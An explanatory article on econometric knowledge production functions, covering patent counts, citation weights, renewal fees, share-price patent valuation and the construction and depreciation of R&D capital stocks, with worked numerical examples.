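# Econometric Knowledge Production Functions in the Economics of R&amp;D

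## What a knowledge production function is

A knowledge production function is an equation that relates the new knowledge a firm, an industry or a country gains to the resources it puts into research. Economists took the idea from the ordinary production function, which relates a factory's output to its workers and machines. Since the 1970s they have estimated knowledge production functions from data on patents, productivity and spending on research and development (R&D), and more recently researchers have fitted similar equations to AI research. Economists usually want to estimate an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory makes 5% more inventions when it spends 10% more, the elasticity is 0.5.

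Managers want such numbers because research is expensive and they want to know whether theirs is profitable. Governments also want to know the social return. The private return to R&D goes to the firm that pays for it, while the social return goes to everyone, including that firm. Suppose a firm spends $100 on research and gains $25 a year from it, and its customers and imitators gain another $25 a year. The private return is 25% and the social return is 50%, roughly what Edwin Mansfield and others found for manufacturing innovations in 1977, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Research and Development*. This gap is the usual argument for public funding, since firms left to themselves would pass over projects that are worth doing. The social return can also be lower than the private return. If the firm's $25 came entirely from a rival's sales, it would be a transfer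 and would add nothing to the social return. Griliches (1979) raised this possibility in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* but thought it less likely.

Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, warn that the return to R&D depends on what a firm does, what its competitors do and how the economy turns out, so there is no reason to expect the same figure in every decade or country.

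### Knowledge and its traces

Nobody can observe the amount of knowledge a laboratory produces. An economist sees the money going in and, some years later, a few traces: patents, higher productivity, profits, a rise in the share price. Pakes and Griliches (1984), in *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, drew this as a diagram. Research spending, R, leads to K, the economically valuable knowledge gained in a period. From K one arrow runs to patents, P, and others run to the things people ultimately care about, the Z's, such as productivity and stock market value. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, then wrote down the simplest equations that fit the picture:

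K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

The first line is the knowledge production function. R has no coefficient there because K has no natural unit, and Griliches measures it in units of R. The error, u, stands for whatever makes a given budget yield more or less knowledge than usual: luck, changing efficiency, and the informal tinkering that no R&D budget records. The second line makes patents an indicator of knowledge, where a is the number of patents per unit of K. Its error, v, covers changes in patents that don't reflect changes in knowledge, for instance in a year when the firm applies to patent fewer of its inventions. In the third line, b is the effect of knowledge on the outcome Z, and e is everything else that affects Z (the full diagram has separate arrows for the other causes that economists can measure).

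Putting the first equation into the other two removes the unobservable:

P = aR + au + v

Z = bR + bu + e

For example, if a firm spends $10 million on R&D and a is 2 patents per million, an economist would expect 20 patents. The firm has a lucky year in research, worth an extra $2 million, so K is 12 and the expected number is actually 24. It files only 21. The economist observes only the spending and the patents, and so finds a surplus of one. That surplus combines a gain of four patents from good research with a loss of three from lax filing.

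The substitution is still useful, because the scatter of patents around R&D comes from au + v, which varies more than v alone. Patents must therefore follow K at least as closely as they follow R. Pakes and Griliches applied this bound to 121 large American firms over 1968–75. Within a typical industry, R&D accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of patents, which makes patents a good guide to which firms produce more knowledge. For changes over time within a firm, the share was only 20 to 25%, and the rest could have been luck in the laboratory, erratic filing or measurement error. The bound also assumes that the errors are additive, and Griliches points out that it fails if patents count some fraction of inventions whose values differ at random.

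### Research productivity or the propensity to patent?

If we add a coefficient c, the productivity of research, to the first equation, it becomes K = cR + u, and the patent equation becomes P = acR + au + v. A regression, which finds the line that best predicts P from R, estimates only the product ac. A slope of 2 could mean that each dollar produces two units of knowledge and each unit yields one patent, or that each dollar produces one unit of knowledge and that unit yields two patents. The regression therefore cannot separate a firm's propensity to patent, the share of its inventions that it chooses to patent, from how good the firm is at research.

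Pakes and Griliches faced this problem. They worked in logarithms, where slopes are elasticities, and their estimate of about 0.6 is the elasticity of knowledge with respect to research multiplied by the elasticity of patents with respect to knowledge. Doubling the research budget might produce well under twice the knowledge, with firms patenting in proportion, or it might produce twice the knowledge, with firms patenting a smaller share as they invent more. The estimate fits both cases equally well, so it can't show by itself whether research has diminishing returns.

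The same problem affects trends. At a given level of R&D, these firms' patents fell by about 4% a year, with the drug industry the only exception. Firms may have become less inclined to patent, for which there was impressionistic evidence, or research may have become less productive, which would fit the falling employment of R&D scientists and engineers at the time. Pakes and Griliches could not distinguish between these explanations using only data on patents and R&D.

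The Z's can help separate luck in research from changes in filing habits, because luck raises both patents and later profits, whereas filing habits change only the patent count. So if firms with unexpectedly many patents go on to have unexpectedly high profits, some of the unexpected patents reflected real knowledge. The covariance between the surprises in P and Z is ab times the variance of u, which can be used to work out the variance of v. This requires u, v and e to be independent of one another, and Pakes and Griliches call it a strong assumption that luck in research has no influence on the decision to patent. A firm would most want to protect an unusually good result.

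The Z's do not record knowledge faithfully either. Griliches gives the example of a faster colour film. Before the invention, people buy 8,000 rolls of the old film at $1. If a government agency licenses the new film freely, they buy 10,000 rolls at the same price, costs and revenue both rise by a quarter, and official statistics will normally record no productivity growth. If instead a monopolist could charge every customer the most they would pay, revenue would be $510,000 and measured productivity would rise about fiftyfold. The invention is the same in both cases, but different people keep the gain, so the K an economist is studying differs too. Share prices can reflect only the knowledge that is valuable to the firm, while economists studying a whole industry's productivity want to measure the social value of knowledge.

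The model also leaves out things its makers knew about. It treats R as determined outside the model, although a lucky year is likely to raise later budgets. It has no theory of when a patent is worth its cost. Griliches says that thinking in terms of a production function for knowledge is "a particularly American view", and that less neoclassical economists would deny both that it is useful and that causation runs only from spending to results.

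### R&D capital in an output equation

Estimates come in two main families. One regresses patents on present and past R&D, as above. The other skips patents and puts research directly into the production function for ordinary output:

Y = A L^α C^β K^γ

Here Y is the firm's output, L its labour and C its buildings and machines, while A stands for all other influences on productivity. K now stands for the R&D capital stock, which is the sum of past R&D spending minus what has lost its value. Griliches acknowledges that this measures an input, since nobody observes the results of the research. He calls it "quite presumptuous" to combine blueprints, skills and patents into one number, though he thinks it little worse than adding haircuts to bushels of wheat in the national accounts.

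The form is known as Cobb-Douglas, and its attraction is that logarithms turn it into a sum that a regression can handle:

log Y = log A + α log L + β log C + γ log K

The exponent γ is the elasticity of output with respect to R&D capital, which is the proportional change in Y divided by the proportional change in K. With γ = 0.07, a firm with 10% more R&D capital has about 0.7% more output. One more dollar of K therefore adds γY/K dollars of output. For a firm with $100 million of output and $20 million of R&D capital, that is 0.07 × 100/20 = 0.35, a gross return of 35% a year. If the capital loses 15% of its value each year, the net return is 20%.

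A second firm with the same output and the same γ, but $50 million of R&D capital, earns a gross return of only 14% and a net return slightly below zero. Because firms differ in their ratio of R&D capital to output, the elasticity and the return cannot both be the same for all of them, and economists have to choose which to hold constant. Hall and colleagues consider a constant return more sensible, because the elasticity should rise with the importance of R&D to the firm, but estimates of the elasticity have proved more stable.

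Adding up past spending also assumes that each year's R&D has the same effect however much the firm already knows. In a footnote, Griliches mentions an alternative yearly function in which new knowledge depends on both current research and the existing stock of knowledge. This raises the large question of whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder.

### Comparing firms, and comparing a firm with itself

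An estimate from any family depends heavily on who is compared with whom. Suppose firm A spends $10 million on R&D and gets 10 patents, while firm B spends $100 million and gets 80. A cross-section estimate compares different firms. B spends ten times as much as A and gets eight times as many patents, so the elasticity is about 0.9 (log 8 / log 10). The next year, B spends $110 million and gets 84 patents. A within-firm estimate compares each firm with itself over time. B's spending rose 10% and its patents rose 5%, so the elasticity is about 0.5.

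The two may disagree because B has abler managers, perhaps, or works in a field with more opportunities for invention. It would then get more patents from any budget and would choose a larger budget for that reason, so the cross-section estimate would attribute to spending some patents that were due to B's managers or field. The usual remedy is a fixed effect, a constant for each firm. If B gets 30% more patents every year than its spending would predict, its constant absorbs the 30%, and only the changes from year to year are left to explain. Pakes and Griliches tested the hypothesis that such constants are unnecessary and clearly rejected it. However, fixed effects discard all the variation between firms, which made up over 90% of the variation in patents in their sample.

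It also doesn't solve simultaneity, which arises when research spending and success each raise the other. A firm with a promising result this year may expand its laboratory immediately. Solving this problem requires an instrument, which is a source of variation in R&D that affects research output only through R&D. Suppose a tax credit open only to firms in one region raises their R&D by 20% relative to firms elsewhere, and their patents rise by 10%. The elasticity is 0.5, and the extra spending did not result from any firm's own success. This reasoning fails if the region introduced something else that helped inventors at the same time, or if firms just relabelled other costs as R&D.

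### From hybrid corn to policy experiments

The subject grew out of a finding in the 1950s that growth in labour and capital explained only a small part of the growth in output. Economists called the large remainder "technical change". In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (Griliches 1998), Zvi Griliches recalls that as a graduate student in Chicago he found this uncomfortable, and believed the new econometric techniques could show how much of the remainder came from deliberate research.

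Griliches started with a single invention, hybrid corn. *Research Costs and Social Returns* (Griliches, 1958) compared the cost of developing it with its benefits to society. This was one of the first calculations of a social return to R&D (Diamond, 2004, *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*). Each dollar of research had returned about $7 a year in perpetuity. Griliches also gave an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which costs and benefits balance, of 35 to 40% a year. He disliked the second measure because compounding at such a rate values a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933. Later work on agricultural research adopted it as the standard anyway, and Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2020) have examined the consequences.

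Hybrid corn was a success, and a return calculated only from successes is a poor guide to the return on research in general, which includes failures. According to Heckman (2006), in *Contributions of Zvi Griliches*, Griliches began to have doubts on this point shortly after the hybrid corn study appeared. A production function avoids the problem by relating all output to all R&D spending, including spending on projects that failed. The first attempts for industry were small. Minasian's, in 1962, covered eighteen chemical firms. Griliches worked towards samples of hundreds, and his 1979 article set out the framework that the field still uses, with R&D capital in a Cobb-Douglas function, lags, depreciation, and knowledge borrowed from other firms and industries.

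Estimating the patent family of functions required data that did not yet exist in usable form. In 1978 the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) began to match the accounts of manufacturing companies to the newly computerised files of the US Patent Office. The two sources had no common identifier for firms, and companies often patented under the names of subsidiaries. Griliches describes how the team wrote a program to match the names and then corrected much of the result by hand. This produced a panel of about 900 firms covering 1958–78. Researchers presented the first results at a conference in 1981, and the paper by Pakes and Griliches appeared in the conference volume.

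Better data did not settle the direction of causation. Griliches had warned in 1979 that R&D responds to output and past profits, so a correlation between research and success can arise in either direction. Economists have since relied increasingly on policies that change R&D for reasons outside firms' control, such as tax credits that reach only some companies or grants that go to applicants just above a cut-off score.

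## Measuring research output with patents

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or using an invention for a fixed number of years. Someone must think the invention is worth the cost of applying, and an examiner must find it new and potentially useful, so every patented invention has passed a commercial test and a technical one. Neither test is very demanding. In the 1970s, the US Patent Office granted about two applications in three. Patent records also go back much further than R&D statistics and cover far more firms, so economists use them despite their serious faults.

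### What a count leaves out

Firms leave many inventions unpatented because they can keep a process secret or rely on being first to market. Griliches thought patents probably cover no more than half of the new knowledge that raises productivity.

The propensity to patent also varies between industries, and the differences are hard to interpret. Drug firms rate patents as more effective than firms in any other industry do, yet they get far fewer patents per R&D dollar than paper firms, which rate patents slightly below average. Good protection encourages drug firms to do more research as well as to patent more of it, so the ratio of patents to R&D spending need not rise. Using that ratio to measure inventiveness would make paper firms look better at research than drug firms.

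Even assigning patents to industries can produce errors. Patent offices sort inventions by technical function, so one American subclass contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. When US officials converted these classes into industries, they counted engine patents under both cars and aircraft. As a result, Japan appeared to be patenting more and more aircraft inventions, although it had only a rudimentary aircraft industry.

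Changes at the patent office can look like changes in invention. Griliches found that US patent applications declined very little in the 1970s, although grants fell for most of the decade and some observers concluded that inventors were running out of ideas. Grants, which had peaked around 1970, depended mainly on the number of examiners, with an elasticity of about one. They dipped sharply in 1979 because the office had no budget to print approved patents. Dating patents by application avoids most of this problem, but counts for the latest years are too low until the office has processed the applications. Pakes and Griliches therefore ended their patent series at 1975, although they had data on grants up to 1978. Differences between countries are harder to correct for. Germany granted only about 35% of applications and France over 90%, so a German patent had passed a stricter test.

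### Do patents measure output or effort?

In the early 1950s the economist Jacob Schmookler hoped to use patents to measure the output of invention and so explain the growing efficiency of the American economy. He found little correlation between total patents and productivity, and began treating patents instead as an index of inventive activity, meaning the hours people spend working out the essentials of a new product or process. This activity is a narrow input, since it excludes both the earlier search for new knowledge and the later development. The index was still useful because there were no general statistics on R&D spending before the late 1950s.

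Once those statistics existed, economists could check how closely patents followed R&D. The usual measure is the R-squared, the share of the variation in patents that R&D accounts for. Griliches puts it at about 0.9 across firms and 0.3 within firms over time. The relationship across firms remains strong after dividing both patents and R&D by the firm's assets, so firm size does not fully explain it. The figure within firms is low partly because firms tend to apply for patents early in a project but spend most of the money on later development. A firm's R&D budget can therefore double when one project reaches its expensive stage, without any new invention to patent.

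Those are typical figures for single industries. When Pakes and Griliches pooled all 121 firms in their sample, R&D accounted for 0.66 of the variance in the logarithm of patents overall and 0.33 of the variance within firms (0.23 after removing the time trend). The overall figure falls with pooling because industries differ in their number of patents per R&D dollar, and a single equation leaves these differences in the error term.

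Both pooled figures are again lower bounds on the share of patent variance that reflects knowledge, because luck in the laboratory also produces knowledge. If such luck accounts for 10 of the 34 percentage points that R&D leaves unexplained, knowledge accounts for 76% of the overall variance rather than 66%.

This reasoning holds only if firms' filing habits are unrelated to their spending. If firms with large research budgets also employ more patent lawyers and patent more of what they invent, then some of the 66% is due to their filing habits. The bound can also fail when inventions differ in value. Suppose every $1 million buys one invention and firms patent every second one. Patents would be proportional to R&D and the bound would be 100%. But if one invention in twenty is worth more than the other nineteen together, the value of a firm's new knowledge depends mostly on whether it found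 one of those, and neither its budget nor its patent count would show this. Griliches expects the truth to lie in between if firms are more likely to patent their more valuable inventions.

### How unequal patents are

In 1957 Barkev Sanders and associates surveyed the owners of a 2% random sample of the US patents issued in 1938, 1948 and 1952. More than half of those who replied had used the invention commercially. Among patents in use that had brought a gain, the mean gain was $577,000 and the median only about $25,000. When patents that had made a loss, had gained nothing or were not yet in use were included, the mean fell to about $112,000 and the median to roughly zero. Later studies of European renewal fees found that 5 to 10% of patents accounted for half the total value of patent rights.

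Patent values are so unequal that an average over a few patents is almost useless. Estimates of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from the renewal studies range from 2 to 3.6. At 3.6, an average over 10 patents has a standard error of 3.6/√10, or 114% of the true mean. For 1,000 patents, it is 11%. If 5% of patents account for half the total value, a firm with 10 patents has a 60% chance of owning none of that 5%, while a firm with 1,000 will own about 50 and rarely fewer than 35.

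The 1957 survey implies much greater inequality. If the gains follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, the survey's mean and median imply a coefficient of variation of about 23. (Griliches gives 2.5, but this is the standard deviation of the logarithm.) Even an average over 1,000 patents would have a standard error of 73% of the mean. F. M. Scherer fitted the same data with a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.5, which has no finite mean. Under this distribution, an average over 1,000 patents would typically be about 100 times as high as an average over 10, because the larger sample is more likely to contain an enormous success. The law of large numbers, which economists often invoke to justify simple counts, would not apply.

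Griliches also worked out how much of the yearly variation in the value of a firm's new patents a count could capture. Take a firm that expects 13 patents a year, worth $0.8 million each on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 × 0.8 = $2.88 million. If the number of patents varies at random around 13, the variance of their total value is

13 × (2.88² + 0.8²) = 116

in squared millions of dollars. The number of patents contributes only 13 × 0.8² = 8.3, or 7%. A count is therefore a poor guide to whether one firm had a good year. It can still distinguish a firm that gets 10 patents a year from one that gets 500, because their expected numbers are so far apart.

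### Weighting by citations

Patents cite earlier related patents, so a patent that many later ones cite was probably important. The simplest citation-weighted count gives each patent one point plus one for every citation it receives. Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested citation weights on CT scanners, using a separate estimate of how much the innovations had benefited buyers. Weighted counts closely followed those benefits, while simple counts followed R&D spending. Schmookler was therefore right to retreat from treating simple counts as a measure of output, at least in this field, but weighted counts did measure it. The weights that best matched the benefits rose more than proportionally with citations.

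In *Market Value and Patent Citations*, Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg extended the test to over 4,800 US manufacturing firms. They compared patents with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's stock market value to the replacement cost of its assets. Citation-weighted patents followed market value more closely than simple counts, mainly because investors put a high value on firms with very highly cited patents.

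Recent patents have had less time to collect citations, a problem that economists call truncation. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) uses a correction from Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg that divides each patent's citations by the average for patents granted in the same year. A 1990 patent with 12 citations scores 1.5 if that year's average is 8, as does a 2005 patent with 3 citations if that year's average is 2. The division also reduces the effect of citation inflation, which occurs when later patents cite more earlier ones than was once usual. But the scaled citations average one in every year, so they can't show whether the average patent has become better or worse. If each patent counts as one plus its scaled citations, the national total for a year is always twice the number of patents.

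Some citations also have little to do with influence, because examiners add many citations to mark the limits of a new patent. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, give the example of a patent for a "Method of swinging on a swing", which the Patent Office granted to a five-year-old in 2002. By 2018 it had 11 citations, including several from patents on DNA-binding proteins. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had 10, the earliest from 1956, because the office did not record citations consistently before 1947.

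Strategic patenting can even reverse the relation between citations and value. Abrams, Akcigit and Grennan, in *Patent Value and Citations*, compared citations with the licensing revenue of firms that earn money from patents without making products. Citations rose with revenue at first and then fell among the most valuable patents. They attributed the fall to defensive patenting, in which a firm patents around a valuable product to keep rivals out. If it succeeds, fewer later inventions cite the patent. Kogan and colleagues found no such reversal in a much larger sample of patents, but they measured value from share prices, so the results are not directly comparable. In a draft paper on drugs, Abrams and Sampat found that citations were only weakly related to either the private or the social value of the drug, so the evidence from scanners may not carry over to every industry.

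### Renewal fees

In many countries an owner must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force. An owner who pays presumably expects the next period of protection to be worth at least the fee. If the fee for the tenth year is $300 and half the owners have stopped paying by then, that year of protection is worth about $300 for the median patent. Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman applied this reasoning to each age at which owners could renew. They assumed a shape for the distribution of patent values and a pattern of decline with age, then estimated the parameters that best fit the observed renewals. Griliches reports their estimates of the average value as about $7,000 per application in France and the UK, and $17,000 per granted patent in Germany.

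German patents had passed a stricter examination, so their higher value gives the method some support. Its main weakness is that it can't show how much the most valuable patents are worth. About 10% of owners pay every renewal fee, which shows only that their patents are worth more than the last fee. The estimated mean therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how much more these patents are worth. Renewals also measure the value of legal protection rather than of the invention itself, which might earn nearly as much without it. Patent rights in these countries were together worth only 10 to 15% of national R&D spending, so firms must have recovered most of their research costs in other ways.

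### Share-price reactions

Investors reveal what they think a patent is worth when news of it moves the share price. Kogan and colleagues used this idea to put a dollar value on 1.8 million US patents granted to listed firms between 1926 and 2010:

1. The US Patent Office issues patents on Tuesdays. Take the firm's share return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the return on the whole market.
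2. Treat the result as the sum of the patent's value, which cannot be negative, and unrelated news, which can go either way.
3. Estimate how much of the movement is due to patents by comparing weeks with and without a grant. Returns vary only slightly more when there is a grant, and patents account for about 1.5% of the variance.
4. Calculate the patent's expected value given the return, and multiply by the firm's market value. If several patents arrive on the same day, divide equally.
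5. Multiply by 2.27. Investors already expected about 56% of applications to succeed, so the price moves by only the remaining 44% of the value.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion receives one patent. Unrelated news typically moves its shares by 4% over three days, and this time they beat the market by 2%. The formula attributes about 0.4% of the firm's value, or $4 million, to the patent, and the last step raises this to $9 million. If the shares had trailed the market by 2%, the estimate would still be about $8.5 million, and a 20% jump would raise it only to about $12 million. Because the price contains so little signal, the estimate depends mostly on the firm's size and the volatility of its shares. In Kogan and colleagues' regressions, citations, technology class and year account for about 20% of the variation in the logarithm of estimated value. Adding firm size raises this to 71%, and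 adding a constant for each firm in each year raises it to 95%.

The remaining variation contains some information. More highly cited patents have higher estimated values even within the same firm and year. This relationship is weak, but it disappeared when Kogan and colleagues replaced the true grant dates with random ones in 500 trials. Firms whose patents had high estimated values also grew faster over the next five years, while their competitors grew more slowly. Citation-weighted counts were not associated with slower growth among competitors, which suggests that share prices are the better guide to private value. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that their average estimate, $10.4 million in 1982 dollars against a median of $3.2 million, is probably too high. In a European survey, inventors thought that 68% of patents would have sold for less than €1 million.

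*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) shows that the method undervalues the best patents and overvalues the worst. The method also assumes that all of a firm's patents in a given year come from one distribution of values. Researchers who use the estimates to test whether, say, science-based patents are worth more than others will therefore find too small a difference. For such comparisons, Arora and colleagues recommend either the unfiltered share returns or a version of the method with a separate distribution for each group. Science-based patents and those from large teams were more valuable under both alternatives and the original method, but the results for research done abroad depended on the approach. The original estimates work better as an explanatory variable, for example to predict what later happens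 to a patent, provided researchers correct the standard errors. Arora and colleagues advise against comparing values across firms or industries, because the method gives higher values to patents of firms with volatile shares. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Federle, Harhoff and Kreyer to replace the equal division in step 4 with weights based on each patent's known characteristics.

### The text of patents

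Share-price measures of patent value cover only listed firms, and citations are scarce before 1947. Kelly and colleagues instead compared the wording of nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, looking for those that differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones.

Their method gives each word in a patent a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that patent and rare in earlier ones. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Thousands of later patents used it too, so a standard formula, which counts documents from all years, would treat the phrase as commonplace. Kelly and colleagues count only patents that came before the older of the two they are comparing, which keeps the phrase's weight high. They then calculate a similarity between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions), and define

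importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years / similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

with each similarity added up over all the patents in the period. A patent with totals of 300 and 100 scores 3. One in the middle of an established field, with 300 and 300, scores only 1.

To test their measure of patent importance, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by this measure and above 54% by citations. Among patents from the same year, they ranked above 78% and 69%, respectively. The measure also predicted citations made after the period it covered, even among patents with the same number of citations up to then. However, pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth by this measure.

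A patent may also score highly only because firms in its field began to patent more, as happened with software, which increases the number of similar patents that follow it. To compare different periods, Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score, which removes the effect of changes in language but also any real change in the quality of the typical patent. The method also matches words rather than meanings, so two descriptions of the same idea in different vocabularies look unrelated. A language model could detect the similarity, but if it were trained on text written after the patents, it would reflect which inventions became famous and so reintroduce the hindsight that Kelly and colleagues excluded.

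### Choosing a measure

Estimates of average patent value range from $7,000 using renewals to over $10 million using share prices. The gap is partly error, but it also arises because renewals measure the value of legal protection on any application, while share prices measure the gain to shareholders of a listed company. The right method therefore depends on the research question.

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
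|---|---|---|
| Which firms do more research, if R&D data are missing? | Simple count by application date | Compare firms within one industry |
| How much did inventions in a field benefit society? | Citation-weighted count, scaled by grant year | Works for CT scanners, less well for drugs |
| How much is patent protection worth to owners? | Renewal fees | The mean depends on the assumed top of the distribution |
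| Do firms with valuable patents grow faster? | Share-price estimates | Listed firms only |
| Is one type of patent worth more to shareholders than another? | Unfiltered share returns, or a separate distribution for each type | Noisy, so use both if possible |
| When did technological breakthroughs occur over the past two centuries? | Text novelty | Sensitive to changes in how much a field patents |
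| Did one firm's research go better this year than last? | None is reliable | A few patents hold most of the value |

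## Turning R&D spending into a capital stock

Patents measure research output, but economists also need a measure of research inputs. A single year's budget is not enough, because firms earn money from past research for years. Most economists therefore add up past spending by the perpetual inventory method, which takes last year's stock, subtracts depreciation and adds this year's real spending. They borrowed the method from the measurement of machines and buildings.

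### Building the stock

The construction has four steps:

1. Deflate the spending. A deflator is a price index that converts money into real quantities. If a firm's R&D spending rises by 8% and the price of research by 3%, its real R&D rises by just under 5%.
2. Set a starting stock. Company records rarely go back to the first research project, so economists assume that real R&D, R, has long grown at a steady rate g while the stock, K, loses a share δ each year. The stock then also grows at g. Each year's spending has to replace what has depreciated and provide the growth, so R = (g + δ)K, and the starting stock is R/(g + δ).
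3. For each later year, apply K(t) = (1 − δ)K(t−1) + R(t).
4. Choose a lag, which means deciding whether this year's output depends on the current stock or an earlier one.

Take a firm with output of 2,000, real R&D of 100 growing 5% a year, and an elasticity of output with respect to R&D capital, γ, of 0.08. Its stock and returns depend heavily on the depreciation rate:

| | δ = 15% | δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
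| Stock at start of year, R/(g + δ) | 500 | 286 |
| Depreciation during the year | 75 | 86 |
| New R&D | 100 | 100 |
| Stock at end of year | 525 | 300 |
| Gross return, γY/K | 32% | 56% |
| Net return, γY/K − δ | 17% | 26% |

The growth rate in step 2 is partly a guess. Hall and colleagues note that some researchers use the growth of R&D during the sample period, others use the growth of output or physical capital, and some assume 3 or 5%. The resulting error in the stock shrinks over time. If an economist assumed 3% growth for this firm, the starting stock at 15% depreciation would be 556 instead of 500. Ten years later, only a fifth of that error would remain, in a stock of more than 800. The error is more serious in a short panel, and two studies found somewhat higher elasticities within firms when they built the stocks from longer records.

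### Why elasticities survive a wrong depreciation rate

Doubling δ in the table cuts the stock by 43%, yet it would hardly change an estimate of γ. In logarithms, the formula for the starting stock becomes

log K = log R − log(g + δ)

If a firm's growth and depreciation rates are steady, the last term is the same every year and the firm's fixed effect absorbs it. The regression then gives the same γ whether δ is 15% or 30%, or even if R replaces K. A cross-section has no fixed effects, but the choice of δ still matters little if growth and depreciation rates vary much less between firms than R&D budgets do, or are unrelated to those budgets. For a firm whose R&D grows 10% a year, doubling δ would cut the stock by 38%, close to the 43% above. Several researchers have tried rates from about 8% to 25% and found little or no difference in the estimated effects of R&D.

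The rate of return has no such protection. Substituting R/(g + δ) for K gives

net return = (γY/R)(g + δ) − δ

In the example, γY/R is 1.6, so each extra percentage point of depreciation raises the gross return by 1.6 points and the net return by 0.6. If the firm spent 200 on R&D with the same γ and output, γY/R would be 0.8, and each extra point would lower the net return by 0.2. An economist who assumes too low a depreciation rate will therefore understate the net return for firms that do little R&D and overstate it for firms that do a lot.

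### Regressions that leave depreciation out

Some economists skip the stock and regress the growth of output on R&D intensity, the ratio of R&D to output. They read the coefficient as the gross return. Output should grow with the *change* in the R&D stock, however, and much of a firm's spending only replaces knowledge that has lost its value. The change in the stock is

R − δK = R − δR/(g + δ) = R × g/(g + δ)

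At 15% depreciation, the firm above spends 100 but adds only 25 to its stock. With a gross return of 32%, those 25 raise output by 8. If the whole 100 is counted as an addition to the stock in a regression, the estimated return is 8%, a quarter of the true figure.

In general, the estimate is too low by a factor of (g + δ)/g. Real R&D in a typical sample grows by 3 to 10% a year. With 15% depreciation, the factor is 2.5 at 10% growth and 6 at 3%. Hall and colleagues thought nobody had previously noticed how large this underestimate was. (They give 5 for the upper end, but their formula yields 6.) Actual corrections have sometimes been smaller than the formula suggests. Hall and Mairesse (1995) found that using net R&D raised estimated returns by only about 5–7%.

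### What depreciation means for knowledge

A firm's R&D capital depreciates as rivals copy its knowledge or invent something better, which reduces what the firm can earn from it. The knowledge itself does not wear out as a machine does. Griliches (1998), in *R&D and Productivity*, gives the example of a drug whose patent expires. The owner's revenue falls, so its private R&D capital has depreciated, but society uses the knowledge more because it is now available to every manufacturer.

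Social depreciation should therefore be slower than private depreciation, though it isn't zero. Griliches mentions carbon copies and shipbuilding, where knowledge lost social value as the industries using it shrank and the people who held it retired or died. New research can also duplicate old knowledge. In an example from Griliches's 1979 article, a firm invests half as much as its predecessors did and develops a product 10% better than theirs. The project may be worthwhile for the firm because it captures most of their profits, but a stock measured by results would rise by only 10%, not the 50% implied by the spending. Nobody has good evidence on the social rate, and applying a firm-level δ to a whole country's R&D would probably understate its stock of useful knowledge.

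### Estimating the private rate

Early researchers generally assumed that R&D capital lost 4 to 7% of its value each year, much like physical capital. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, instead estimated the rate from patent renewals in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland in the 1930s.

If a patent's yearly revenue falls at rate δ and its renewal fee rises at rate f, the initial revenue needed to justify renewal rises at rate f + δ. When initial revenues follow a Pareto distribution with exponent β, the share of patents still in force falls at a constant rate of β(f + δ). Fees rose by 8.5% a year in the Netherlands and 14.3% in Switzerland, so Swiss owners should have abandoned their patents faster. Differences like this between countries identify β, and the rest of the decline identifies δ. Pakes and Schankerman estimated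 β at 0.57 and δ at 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 36% for δ. At these estimates, about 17% of the remaining Dutch patents and 20% of the Swiss ones would lapse each year.

Four countries are few for estimating two parameters separately, and the method assumes that β and δ were the same in all of them. Pakes and Schankerman also left out Germany, where renewals did not fit a Pareto distribution. As an independent check, they used a survey of about 35 firms, in which companies typically considered the results of product research "virtually obsolete" after nine years. If that means revenue had fallen to a tenth of its initial level, the decay rate is 26%. At the 5% rate common in earlier work, revenue after nine years would still be 64% of its initial level, too much to call the research obsolete. Another study of renewals, by Bosworth in 1978, found a decay rate of only 10 to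 15%.

A second approach estimates depreciation from stock prices. Suppose an economist measures R&D capital assuming 15% depreciation and finds that investors value each dollar of it at 63 cents. If firms invest until another dollar of R&D capital is worth a dollar, the true stock must be 63% of the measured one. With R&D growing at 5%, the true depreciation rate δ must satisfy (0.05 + 0.15)/(0.05 + δ) = 0.63, so δ is about 27%. Hall and colleagues report the same overall rate from market values of American manufacturers over 1974–2003, with 15% for pharmaceuticals and 36% for electrical products.

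Bronwyn Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D: The Depreciation Problem*, compared this approach with one based on production functions. Market values implied depreciation of 20 to 40%, depending on the period. Production functions for the same population of firms implied rates near zero or even negative, which would mean that old research gained value. The production-function method assumes that firms balance the productivity of R&D capital against its yearly cost, which includes depreciation. In the 1970s and early 1980s, firms invested heavily in R&D although its measured productivity was low, so the method yields a low cost of capital and therefore low depreciation. Hall suggests that firms may have expected higher productivity later.

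The production-function estimates of depreciation are also suspect for a mathematical reason. The yearly cost of the true stock is (r + δ)K, where r is the return investors require. Since K = R/(g + δ), this equals R(r + δ)/(g + δ). When r and g are equal, δ cancels out and the cost is R whatever the depreciation rate. Hall found that R&D growth was close to the interest rate in much of the data, so productivity was of little use for estimating depreciation.

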